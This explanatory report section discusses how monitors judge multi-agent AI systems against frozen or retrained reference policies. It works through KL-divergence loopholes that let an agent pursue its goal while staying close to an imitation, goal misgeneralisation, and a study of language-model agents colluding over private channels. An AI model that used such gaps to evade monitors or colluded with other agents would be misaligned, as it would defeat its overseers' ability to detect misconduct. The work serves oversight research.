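A small test in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) shows how to look for the problem. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner of a grid, and the lava that the agent must avoid never moves. The test then moves both to show whether the agent learned to reach the goal or to go to the corner. The thesis uses this case to argue for decision-tree policies, which a person can read. In the lake example, a monitor could read such a policy to see whether the catch depends on the stock.

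Brown and Young studied how training determines these extrapolations. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then another. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training had determined these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored how strongly an agent preferred each object, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs not used to compute them.

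Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that had no part in the second task. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

These agents are deliberately simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in commercial use. Still, a saved network used as a frozen reference may behave steadily and purposefully in a new environment because of a preference that nobody noticed during approval, so steady behaviour is not evidence that the reference is sound. Brown and Young could also predict much of the unfamiliar behaviour from the sequence of training tasks, which is a good reason to save the training history along with the weights.

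### When old skills stop working

A saved policy can also become less competent when the environment changes. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the reward was always in the southern quadrant. The agent collected the reward in 98.6% of runs there, but in only 71.1% when they moved the reward to the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. A comparison agent trained with rewards all over the room succeeded in more than 98% of runs wherever the reward was. Testing only in the south would have shown almost no difference between the two agents.

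*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) measured a similar loss in agents that operate websites. Four methods first learned skills (reusable procedures) on versions of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The researchers then updated the sites but, for each of 355 tasks, kept the same goal, relevant objects, necessary functions and test of success. The table averages results from the original and updated sites. The skill failures cover only the three methods that call skills explicitly.

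| Added disturbance | Tasks completed | Skill calls that failed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.97% | 9.83% | 8.49 |
| Altered layout and page elements | 35.23% | 16.70% | 9.38 |
| Pop-ups that block actions | 18.69% | 27.60% | 11.99 |

Updating the sites lowered success even without blocking pop-ups. One method, ASI, completed 53.65% of tasks on the original sites, 41.84% on the updated sites and 15.79% on updated sites with the pop-ups.

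If a monitor used such a policy as the frozen reference, it would judge the live agent against one that usually fails. The live agent could then cause serious disruption and still look no worse than the reference. The benchmark measured ability, not cooperation, so it cannot show how often a monitor would judge wrongly. It also tested models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and stronger models may recover better.

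Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss by keeping ASI's skill library fixed and changing only how the agent chose among its skills and basic actions, using evidence of what the current page allowed. Average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%, and from 26.68% to 33.23% on the original sites with pop-ups. A monitor could similarly rule out actions that are impossible in the new state and let the frozen policy choose among the rest. This would repair failures of execution, but a fishing agent's frozen policy could still choose to catch 10 fish after that had become too many.

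### Why a fitted imitation needs more caution

If only records of the old policy's behaviour survive, the monitor has to use an imitation of that policy. In a novel state, the imitation's behaviour depends on how both the old agent and the fitting method extrapolate.

A common method trains a neural network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examined networks of this type that output an expected action and a variance, which expresses uncertainty. In one case, where the demonstrations showed a simulated hand opening a door, the network's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, so it indicated the least uncertainty where there was no data. The variance of a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar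 a state is to recorded ones, increased away from the data.

A reference policy with too small a variance can determine the verdict on an agent. In the distance measure that Rudner and colleagues studied, the gap between two policies' expected actions is squared and divided by twice the reference's variance. Suppose a network and a Gaussian process both predict a catch of 10 from a stock of 62.5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and an agent's expected catch is 4. The gap contributes 6² / (2 × 0.1²) = 1,800 under the network, but only 6² / (2 × 3²) = 2 under the Gaussian process. A cautious agent would fail against the network only because the network's standard deviation is too small. A monitor should therefore check coverage separately instead of relying on a fitted network's standard deviation.

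An imitation can also represent its uncertainty accurately and still permit too much. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a common training safeguard, in which developers reward an agent for some goal but penalise it for moving away from a base policy, usually an imitation of people they trust. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for the action divided by the base policy's probability. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, the divergence for that step is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

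The theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, ξ. It considers every policy that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and updates the weights as it sees the trusted policy act. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. Let U be the agent's goal, and v any value below the best the agent could achieve under ξ's predictions. Then there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

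KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and vξ is v multiplied by the probability ξ assigned to the history so far. The constant d is small and accounts for the code for a search and a few conditions. If the goal and the event are simple to describe, the bound can be low, so an agent can pursue its goal almost perfectly while staying close to the imitation. The bound does not depend on how the trusted policy behaves.

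The proof works by adding a switch to each candidate policy. In the lake, one candidate is "take 10", and another is "take 10 until the stock first falls below 100, then take as much as possible". If the extra condition lengthens the program by 10 bits, the altered candidate starts with at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Both make the same predictions as long as the stock stays at 100, so even a million more records would not change that ratio. When the stock first falls below 100, an agent can switch to the altered candidate's behavior by taking one improbable step. After that step, the imitator assigns a high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds little further penalty.

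More data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training data.

### Close to the imitation, far from the original

Unlike ordinary distances, the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A monitor therefore can't infer that the agent is close to the old policy just because the agent is close to the imitation and the imitation is close to the old policy. Suppose the old policy never empties the lake, while the imitation and the agent each do so 1% of the time. The divergence from the agent to the imitation is zero, and the divergence from the old policy to the imitation is about 0.01. But the divergence from the agent to the old policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes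 does something the old policy never would.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence makes the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if training limits only total variation distance, the actions that become more probable are exactly those that best serve the agent's goal, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A 5% limit allows a 5% chance of an action the trusted policy would never take. A finite KL divergence from a perfect copy rules out such an action.

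Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument by training a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in written conversations. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agents learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too. Most of their KL divergence came from switching to silence, and little came from staying silent. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's conversations better in 84.7% of comparisons with the agents limited to 10, and in 88.7% with those limited to 20.

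A divergence of 10 corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this share of real conversations would include a teacher repeatedly ignoring the student. The imitation had therefore given silence more probability than people would. In longer conversations, the agents were silent at least as often, even though the divergence per word was lower. An average over all actions can therefore hide a permanent change of behaviour. The experiment did not test the full theorem, since a language model is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the silent policy's simplicity did not come from being optimal.

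These results concern penalties during training, when an agent searches for behaviour that earns reward without much divergence. They may not carry over to a monitor's verdict, because an agent that never trained against the monitor has had no pressure to find gaps in the imitation and may never use them. They are more likely to apply if developers train or select agents by whether they pass the monitor. In either case, old records cannot rule out simple misconduct in a state they do not contain. A monitor can reduce one part of the problem by not feeding the agent's new actions back to the imitation as if the approved policy had taken them. Repeated misconduct then remains improbable under the imitation at every step, and the monitor can add up the divergence across steps.

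### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian base policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person or policy it imitates. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a chosen fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities often sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

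Suppose one plausible model takes 10 fish with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, while another takes 10 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. The imitator takes 10 with probability 0.6, takes 8 with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If the plausible models are instead "take 10" and "take a tenth of the stock", the imitator takes 10 from a full lake without asking, because both models do. At a stock of 62.5 the models have no action in common, so the imitator always asks.

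If α is small enough, the demonstrator's true policy stays in the plausible set with high probability. While it is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore gets zero probability, which restores the safeguard that the ordinary Bayesian imitator loses.

The guarantee can help a monitor rule out a change in behavior, but not establish one. If the imitator gives an action some probability, the old policy would sometimes have taken it, so the agent has not departed from what it used to do. But the imitator may give an action zero probability because the plausible models disagree about it, so a zero doesn't show that the agent's behavior has changed.

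Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the method with an imaginary travel agency, where the imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, and a client needed a restaurant in about three-eighths of them. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The human agent was available throughout, and its true policy was among the models.

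A monitor may have neither advantage. If the old agent no longer exists, the imitator cannot query it, and the people who approved the agent can only say what they would have accepted, which is a human reference. The exact method also requires too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open problem. Several separately trained imitations might stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the imitations cover all the important possibilities.

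### Abstaining and indexing

Even without that imitator, a monitor can decline to use the frozen reference outside the old data. For the lake, the old data cover a stock of 100 with a growth factor of 2, and a monitor might also accept values close to these. In any other state, the monitor should report "no verdict from the frozen reference" and then compare the agent's behavior with some other standard.

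A monitor's decision to abstain must not count as clearing the agents. Their own overfishing takes the stock from 100 to 62.5, so a monitor who stopped judging at that point would reward them for leaving the states the reference covers. Abstaining can also leave the reference with very little use, because every state after a permanent fall in growth is novel.

If the monitor knows what changed and how it should affect conduct, it can adjust the old baseline. Operators of wholesale electricity markets do something similar when they check whether power plants are charging too much. ISO New England's *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) provides for reference levels based on a plant's accepted offers, on market prices and on its costs, with separate provisions for fuel price adjustments and for cases where the cost-based level takes precedence. For several types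 of offer, it also sets consequences for failing both a conduct test and a market impact test.

NYISO, which runs New York's electricity market, uses an indexed baseline to set how far some offers may exceed their reference level in areas with limited transmission capacity:

threshold = 2% × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours

The average price covers the past 12 months, "adjusted for fuel price changes", and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If the adjusted average is $50 and transmission was constrained for 876 hours, the threshold is $10. If higher fuel prices raise the adjusted average to $80, the threshold becomes $16. If there is a lower general threshold, it applies instead.

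NYISO uses a seller's past conduct to help estimate how the seller would bid under competition, which is the standard it applies. When a seller without enough competition withholds power, NYISO may replace its bid with a default equal to the reference level. Under NYISO's rules, the purpose is to make the seller bid as if it faced workable competition, and the operator must try to avoid bids below marginal cost.

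The same adjustment corrects both errors in the lake example. An agent's old catch of 10 was a fifth of the largest catch the lake could sustain. When growth slows, that maximum falls from 50 to 20, so the monitor multiplies the agent's old catch by 0.4 to get 4. When the lake's capacity and stock double, the maximum doubles too, so the monitor doubles the old catch to 20.

But the monitor has to choose the right index. Scaling the catch by the growth factor gives 10 × 1.25/2 = 6.25, which would still empty the lake if all five agents took that much. Scaling it by the net growth rate, which falls from 100% to 25%, gives 2.5 and would flag an agent that took its fair share of 4. The index should also come from measurements that the agent cannot influence, or the reference loses its protection against manipulation.

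Indexing works best when the change has a single, well-understood cause. If growth slows while one agent's needs rise and a new fishing fleet arrives, no simple multiplier gives the right catch, and the monitor has to work out again what cooperation requires.

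## Retraining a cooperative policy as the reference

When a simple index cannot update the old baseline, a monitor can work out what cooperation now requires and train a policy to do it. This retrained reference does not depend on the old conditions, so it avoids the errors that the frozen reference caused in the lake example. But judgments based on it depend on training choices, most of all the objective.

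### Building and testing the reference

The procedure has five steps:

1. Model the new environment, including states that agents reach only through misconduct. In the lake, training should start from many different stocks, because a policy that has only met a full lake may prescribe anything in a depleted one.
2. State the cooperative objective, which means whose rewards count, how to combine them and how much weight the future gets.
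3. Train all the agents together on that objective.
4. Repeat the training from several random starts.
5. Test the resulting policies before judging anyone by them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built the cooperative policies for amTFT in much this way. Two players that train on their summed reward are equivalent to one learner that controls both and maximises that sum, so the standard convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. Players that each train on their own reward may never settle on a policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong. In Pong, the players with the summed reward learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

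Training a large neural network can still produce a mediocre policy, so the monitor has to test the result. If the environment is simple enough to solve by hand, the trained policy should match the exact answer, which for the slowed lake is a total catch of 20 from a full stock. Policies from different training runs should also cooperate when the monitor mixes them. The monitor can also run the whole procedure on the old environment, where the growth factor is 2 and the catch should be about 10 each. If it isn't, the agent that people approved would fail against this reference, and the monitor needs to find out whether the training or the approval was at fault.

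### Choosing the weight on the future

Training usually discounts later rewards. A reward in the next period counts δ times as much as one now, a reward two periods away δ² times as much, and so on. A catch of c fish in every period is then worth c/(1 − δ).

Before growth slows, conserving the lake is worth 50/(1 − δ) to the group. After growth slows, conserving it gives the group 20 fish a period, worth 20/(1 − δ), while emptying it at once gives 100 fish and nothing afterwards.

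| δ | Conserving before the change | Conserving after the change | Emptying the lake | Best joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 100 | Empty it in both cases |
| 0.75 | 200 | 80 | 100 | Conserve before, empty after |
| 0.9 | 500 | 200 | 100 | Conserve in both cases |

A fish left in the water becomes g fish in the next period, and these are worth gδ now. Conserving is therefore best when gδ is greater than 1, which requires δ to be above 0.5 when g = 2 and above 0.8 when g = 1.25.

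At δ = 0.75, a correctly trained reference would have each of the five agents take 20 fish, which empties the lake. An agent that took 20 would match the reference, and one that took 4 would appear to have taken 16 too few. At δ = 0.9, the reference takes 4, so the agent that took 4 would match it and the one that took 20 would appear to have taken 16 too many. Running the procedure on the old environment wouldn't expose the problem, because at δ = 0.75 the policy for the old lake is the familiar 10 fish each.

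Whether 0.75 is a mistake depends on why it was chosen. If there is a real 25% chance each period that the lake will dry up, and the agents have no other reason to value the future less, δ = 0.75 is right and conserving wastes fish. But engineers often choose δ to make training work. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to retrain a player in Pong but found their learning algorithm unstable when δ was close to 1, as the experiment required. A monitor who lowered δ to make training stable would also change the standard of conduct.

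The length of the simulated game has a similar effect. If every simulation of the lake ends after ten periods, the best joint policy conserves for nine periods and takes all 100 fish in the tenth. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained on Coins games that could end at any step and lasted 500 steps on average. This works like a δ of 0.998 and leaves the players no fixed final step to exploit.

A monitor should therefore fix δ in advance, give a reason for it, and state the range of δ over which the verdict holds. If the verdict is "took 6 fish too many, for any δ above 0.8", readers can see that they would have to believe δ is 0.8 or lower to disagree.

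### Whose rewards, and on what terms

The objective also has to account for everyone the conduct affects. For example, a policy trained only on the summed profits of Sivachandran and Paleja's simulated sellers would keep prices high at the customers' expense. In the lake, no simulated agent represents the people who will fish there later, so their interests enter only through δ or a separate requirement to leave the fish stock intact.

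Maximizing a plain sum can also make the reference too strict. Suppose all five agents take 10 fish each in the first period after the change and leave the lake with 62.5. With δ above 0.8, the best joint policy closes the fishery for two periods while the stock recovers to 78.1 and then 97.7, and then allows about 3.5 fish each. If the agents need some fish every period to survive, as Rehm's did, a monitor using this reference would classify catching those fish as defection. The monitor can prevent this by including the need in the objective, for instance with a heavy penalty whenever an agent's catch falls below its minimum. The recovery then takes longer, and may be impossible if the needs are too large.

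### Inferring the objective from past behaviour

A monitor might infer the agent's aims from its old behaviour, instead of choosing an objective, and work out how an agent with those aims would act now. This approach comes from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas criticised economists who fitted models to past behaviour and used them to forecast the effects of new government policies. He argued that people choose their decision rules to suit their circumstances, so when a policy changes the circumstances, the rules change too, and the fitted model no longer applies.

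Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, gave an example from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to gain a set distance, and one team almost always kicked the ball away on the fourth when it was deep in its own half. That record is a good guide to next week's game if the rules stay the same. But if the league announced that teams would get six downs, nobody who knew the sport would expect the team to keep kicking on the fourth. A reference policy frozen before the change would still kick, so it poorly predicts how even an honest agent will behave under new rules.

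The economists' remedy is to estimate the aims behind the decision rule, which are more stable than the rule itself. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, did this for Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used ten years of monthly mileage and engine-replacement records for 104 buses to estimate how Zurcher traded off the cost of maintenance against the cost of unexpected breakdowns, including lost customer goodwill, which did not appear in any ledger. He described this as the inverse of the usual problem, since he started from the decisions and worked back to the objective.

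Once the aims are known, the analyst changes the circumstances and solves the problem again. *Counterfactuals*, a page in the documentation for the econirl software package, does this with a fitted model of engine replacement. Raising the replacement cost from 3.07 to 4.00, in the model's own units, lowers the probability of replacing an engine in a given state of wear from 8.6% to 5.5%. Changing how fast engines wear out, with the aims held fixed, raises it only to 8.8%. In a simulation where the true aims were known, the re-solved policies came within 0.0067 of the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate econirl page, also titled *Counterfactuals*, reports a similarly small error after one available action was removed. These tests are favourable because the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the data.

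Even a perfect prediction of what this agent would do does not establish what a cooperative agent should do. If the agent has only ever cared about its own catch, the re-solved policy will overfish wherever that increases its catch, and a monitor who used that policy as the reference would not flag the agent's selfish behaviour, because it matched the prediction. The prediction is useful for judging whether the agent's behaviour changed because its circumstances changed or because its aims did.

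Old records may not reveal the aims that matter, either. Suppose an agent always wanted the largest discounted catch for the group. It would have conserved the lake before the change with any δ above 0.5, but it will conserve it afterwards only if its δ is above 0.8. Years of conservation before the change don't show whether its δ is that high. Rust's records were more informative because Zurcher repeatedly had to decide whether to pay for an engine now or risk a breakdown later, so Rust could test statistically whether he looked ahead at all. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* corrected discrepancies in the data, repeated the six main tests and got essentially the same p-values. A monitor needs records of decisions like Zurcher's, which weigh the present against the future, before relying on an inferred objective.

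### When there is more than one way to cooperate

Training on summed rewards gives a usable standard only if the cooperative policies are interchangeable. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that if two training runs each produce a cooperating pair, player 1 from one run will also cooperate with player 2 from the other, and that every such pair splits the total reward the same way. Otherwise, they note, the players must agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem they leave open.

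The assumption fails in the lake. The group catches 20 fish whether all five agents take 4 or one takes 8 and the others take 3 each, so training on the sum doesn't favor either split. Suppose one run produces the equal split and another the unequal one. An agent that takes 8 is 4 over the limit under the equal split but within it under the unequal one. If the monitor puts that agent together with four from the equal run, the group takes 24 and the lake opens the next period with 95 fish, even though each agent's policy counts as cooperative under one of the runs.

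Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when agents are trained on different standards of fairness. In one of their games, two players choose B or S and get nothing unless they choose the same. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, and if both choose S they get 2 each. Maximising the sum of the payoffs favours B, with 5 against 4. Maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours S, with 2 against 1. Maximising the product favours a shared coin toss between the two, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either B or S alone. All three standards are impartial, in that swapping the players' names makes no difference. But if one player maximises the sum and the other maximises the worse-off player's payoff, they choose differently and both get nothing.

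Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The pairs usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, where one outcome stands out as cooperative. In two games with several reasonable outcomes, pairs did slightly worse when both agents had trained on the same standard and much worse when they had trained on different ones.

One of those games was a version of Coins with some coins that the players can only collect together. Always collecting these gives the largest total but favours one player. Under a standard that also accounts for inequality, the other player may sometimes take a coin alone. An amTFT agent classified some of its partner's actions as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial standard. A monitor with a single retrained reference can also mistake an agent following a different impartial standard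 for a defector.

A change in the environment can create such a disagreement. In the game with B and S, suppose that B used to give the two players 2.5 and 1. S then had the higher sum, 4 against 3.5, and the higher payoff for the worse-off player, 2 against 1. If the first player's payoff from B now rises to 4, B has the higher sum, but S is still better for the worse-off player. Choosing by the sum now gives the second player 1 instead of 2, although no payoff has fallen. Stastny and colleagues list this as a known property of the summed standard. A monitor who retrained on the sum would then flag the second player for keeping to S, which was the better choice by both standards before the change.

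One response is to let the agent accept several standards, as Stastny and colleagues did by modifying amTFT. When the agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behavior it classifies as defection. In the B and S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. The flexible agents were easier to exploit, though, because an agent that accepts two standards follows whichever one its partner insists on.

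A monitor faces the same trade-off. If it clears every agent that can point to some cooperative solution, each of the five agents can cite the one in which it takes 8, and together they take 40, twice what the lake can replace. The monitor should therefore look for a single acceptable solution that fits all the agents' conduct. It can also reject solutions that no impartial standard supports. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two outcomes with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but that outcome has a smaller total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff.

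### Keeping the standard from drifting with the conduct

Retraining takes less time if it starts from the agent's current policy, but the reference may then retain some of the behavior it is used to judge. The worse the agent behaves before the monitor retrains, the more lenient the reference becomes. Suppose a short training run closes half the gap between the starting catch and the cooperative catch of 4. If the agent currently takes 10, the reference catch is 7. If the agent has already raised its catch to 16, the reference catch is 10, and a later catch of 10 passes.

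The partners used in training also matter. For example, the monitor might copy the other four agents as they are now, each taking 10 from the slowed lake, and train only the fifth.

- If the fifth agent trains for its own catch, it learns to take the remaining 60 fish immediately, because the others would soon take most of them.
- If it trains for the group's total catch, with δ above 0.8, it learns to take nothing, because each fish it leaves grows before the others take it. The lake is still empty after the fourth period.

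With the reference from the selfish run, the monitor would excuse any behavior, and with the one from the group run, it would expect one agent to make up for the other four. Neither reference gives the 4 fish that cooperation among all five requires. To get that number, the monitor has to train all five agents together without relying on their present habits.

Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one Coins player's policy and trained a new, selfish player against it. The new player learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, and it also learned to take every coin when its partner was selfish. It learned to cooperate only with an amTFT partner, which punished defection. The same training method can therefore produce an exploiter or a cooperator, depending on the partner used in training.

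To prevent drift, the monitor should start each run from random policies, keep the objective fixed and retrain when measurements of the environment change, not when the agents' behavior changes. If the runs produce different policies, it should prefer those that score highest on the objective, not those that most resemble the agent. Some rollouts that forecast harm or assess retaliation should still include the agent's current partners, but those partners shouldn't determine what counts as cooperation.

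### Allowing time to learn

The monitor trains the reference with the new growth factor already in the simulator, while the agent has to discover it. Unless the monitor allows for this, it will mistake ordinary ignorance for misconduct. Lucas makes a similar point about government policy. When a policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of the change only gradually, and their responses are hard to predict. There is some hope of forecasting their responses if the government instead announces a rule that they understand.

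Online learning, the study of systems that must act while they are still learning, has two measures that help here. Static regret compares a learner's total loss with that of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and held fixed for the whole record. Dynamic regret compares it with the total loss from making the best choice in each period. For example, suppose the right catch is 10 for four periods and 4 for the next six, and ignore for now how catches affect the stock. The loss in each period is how far the learner's catch is from the right one.

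| Policy | Catches over ten periods | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Frozen policy | 10 throughout | 36 |
| Best fixed catch in hindsight | 4 throughout | 24 |
| Best catch in each period | 10 four times, then 4 six times | 0 |

The agent's static regret is 12 − 24 = −12, and its dynamic regret is 12. The comparator for static regret is a catch of 4, not the frozen policy. Nobody had approved that catch, and it would have been too cautious for the first four periods. Because the agent adapted, it beat every fixed policy, so we would find no fault with it if we judged it by static regret, even though it overfished for three periods. Dynamic regret counts those periods, but the count starts at the moment of the change, before the agent could have known about it.

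A fair allowance lies between these. The monitor can simulate a compliant learner that starts with the approved policy, has the same information as the agent, and moves to the cooperative policy as soon as the evidence supports it. That learner's dynamic regret is the unavoidable regret from having to learn about the change, and the monitor counts only the agent's regret beyond it. In the actual lake, catches change the later stock, so the monitor has to simulate the learner from the moment of the change instead of scoring it on the agent's own record.

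In the earlier example, one agent overfishes while the others follow the reference. It catches 10 fish in the first period and the others catch 4 each, which leaves 74. Under the old conditions, those 74 would have refilled the lake, but the next period opens with 92.5. An agent that can see the stock can now calculate that the growth factor is 92.5/74 = 1.25, so the allowance covers the first debit of 4.5 fish but not the debit of 5.625 for taking 10 again. If growth varied randomly from period to period, a careful learner would need more observations and the allowance would be larger. If the operator had announced the slowdown beforehand, the allowance would be zero.

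The monitor shouldn't base the allowance on how quickly the agent under review learned, because that would excuse an agent for learning slowly. It should also grant the allowance only once for each real change, so an agent in its twentieth period on a steady lake can't still be excused as learning. The allowance affects only how the monitor judges the agent and doesn't reduce the loss of fish.

Even a fast learner may not know how long a change will last. Suppose δ is 0.75. If growth slows permanently, the best joint policy empties the lake, at 20 fish each. If growth slows for one period and then recovers, the best joint policy takes 12 each, takes nothing in the next period, and then returns to 10 each. The two cases look identical when the agent has to act. At δ = 0.9, the best catch is 4 each in both cases, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. When the best catch does depend on the duration,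 the monitor should train the reference on the range of durations a reasonable agent would have considered, not on the actual duration.

### Regret in teams of language models

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures the regret of teams of language-model agents against a cooperative standard. The team has a stated objective F, and its regret is F(x*) − F(x), where x is the combination of choices the agents made and x* is the best combination. Where the best combination is unknown, the researchers substitute the result of a nominal run, in which the same kind of team does the task without collusion. This substitute is practical, but as with any standard based on current conduct, the standard is low if the team already cooperates badly.

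The agents discuss the task over several rounds, but each environment scores only their final choices. In one environment, each agent claims a software task. The score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed, and falls with the agents' costs and with duplicate claims. Nakamura and colleagues chose this single-step design because it makes the intended objective explicit and lets an auditor recalculate the score after changing some agents' choices, without running the whole episode again. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether a loss came from the suspected agents, from delayed effects or from what others learned along the way. But the design leaves out the harm that matters most in the lake, where scoring only one period's catch would reward the agents for emptying it.

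In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel in addition to the public one. They kept the task and instructions the same and did not mention collusion. To measure collusion in the agents' messages, they had another language model rate the messages from 0 to 5. To measure it in the agents' actions, they used coalition advantage, which is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. An agent's regret is the reward it could have gained by changing only its own choice.

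Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not establish any effect on actions. Advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. When the researchers instead told the pair to maximise its joint reward, advantage increased in 15 models, and the rating rose by at least one point in 15.

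Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but whose actions are often not collusive. In one test with Kimi-K2-Instruct, they let the colluding agents act first, in case other agents had been taking the best options. The colluders still gained little, even though better choices were available. Some models may carry out their plans. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 random set-ups instead of 10, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). However, they had picked that model because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

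Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the judge model's ranking agreed with theirs fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, the simplest question, but less well on questions about manipulation. The experiment also could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra opportunity to talk. Two honest agents may coordinate better with an additional channel, and any advantage they gain from avoiding duplicate work would look like a small success for a coalition.

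A monitor shouldn't rely on the team's total alone, because collusion can shift benefits between agents without reducing the total. In a simulated hospital network, the researchers told some agents to favour their own coalition. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, its members usually came out ahead, yet the team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as without collusion. A reference trained on the total therefore needs a separate standard for how benefits are divided among the agents.

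## How simulator errors enter the retrained reference

The retrained reference learns its conduct in a simulator, a model of the changed environment and of the other agents in it. If the model is wrong, training can work perfectly and still produce the wrong standard. The error reaches the verdict in four steps:

1. The monitor builds a simulator that differs from the real environment.
2. Training finds the policy that best serves the cooperative objective in the simulator.
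3. A compliant agent works in the real environment, where a different policy serves that objective best.
4. The monitor compares the agent with the reference and treats the difference as misconduct. If an agent's misconduct happens to resemble the reference, the monitor clears it.

Longer training doesn't help, because it only brings the reference closer to the best policy for the wrong model.

### A wrong growth factor in the lake

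In the slowed lake, the true growth factor is 1.25 and each of the five agents can take 4 fish from a full stock. Suppose the monitor sets the weight on the next period at δ = 0.95 and tolerates catches up to 1 fish above the reference.

| Growth factor in the simulator | Reference catch | Agent that takes 4 | Agent that takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.82 | Flagged, 2.18 too many | Flagged, 5.18 too many |
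| 1.25 (true) | 4 | Cleared | Flagged, 3 too many |
| 1.5 | 6.67 | Cleared | Cleared, 0.33 above |

The low estimate causes a false alarm against the agent that correctly takes 4. The high estimate clears the agent that takes 7, although the lake cannot support that catch. If all five agents take 7, the stock falls from 100 to 81.25, then 57.8, then 28.5, which is too little for the fourth period's catch of 35.

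Debits have the same fault, because the rollouts run in the same simulator. When an agent takes e fish too many and the group then refills the lake, the agent keeps e(1 − g/5) and the other four lose 4ge/5 between them. In the true lake, a catch of 7 has a debit of 2.25 and the others lose 3. In the simulator with g = 1.5, the same catch has a debit of 0.23 and the others lose 0.4. In the simulator with g = 1.1, the correct catch of 4 has a debit of 1.70 and the others appear to lose 1.92, so it meets the definition of defection. An agent that took 4 fish every period would exceed a debit threshold of 10 in the sixth, and the monitor would flag it even though it had never overfished. More rollouts would reduce the random error in each debit but not this bias.

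The monitor can limit the damage by querying the reference on the actual stock in every period. The policy trained with g = 1.5 leaves 66.7 fish, which grow to 83.3 in the real lake. The policy then takes 16.7 and leaves 66.7 again, so a group that followed it would catch 3.33 fish each per period from then on, instead of 4. But if the monitor turned the policy's first action into a fixed limit of 6.67 fish each, and the group fished at that limit, the lake would hold fewer than 4 fish by the fifth period.

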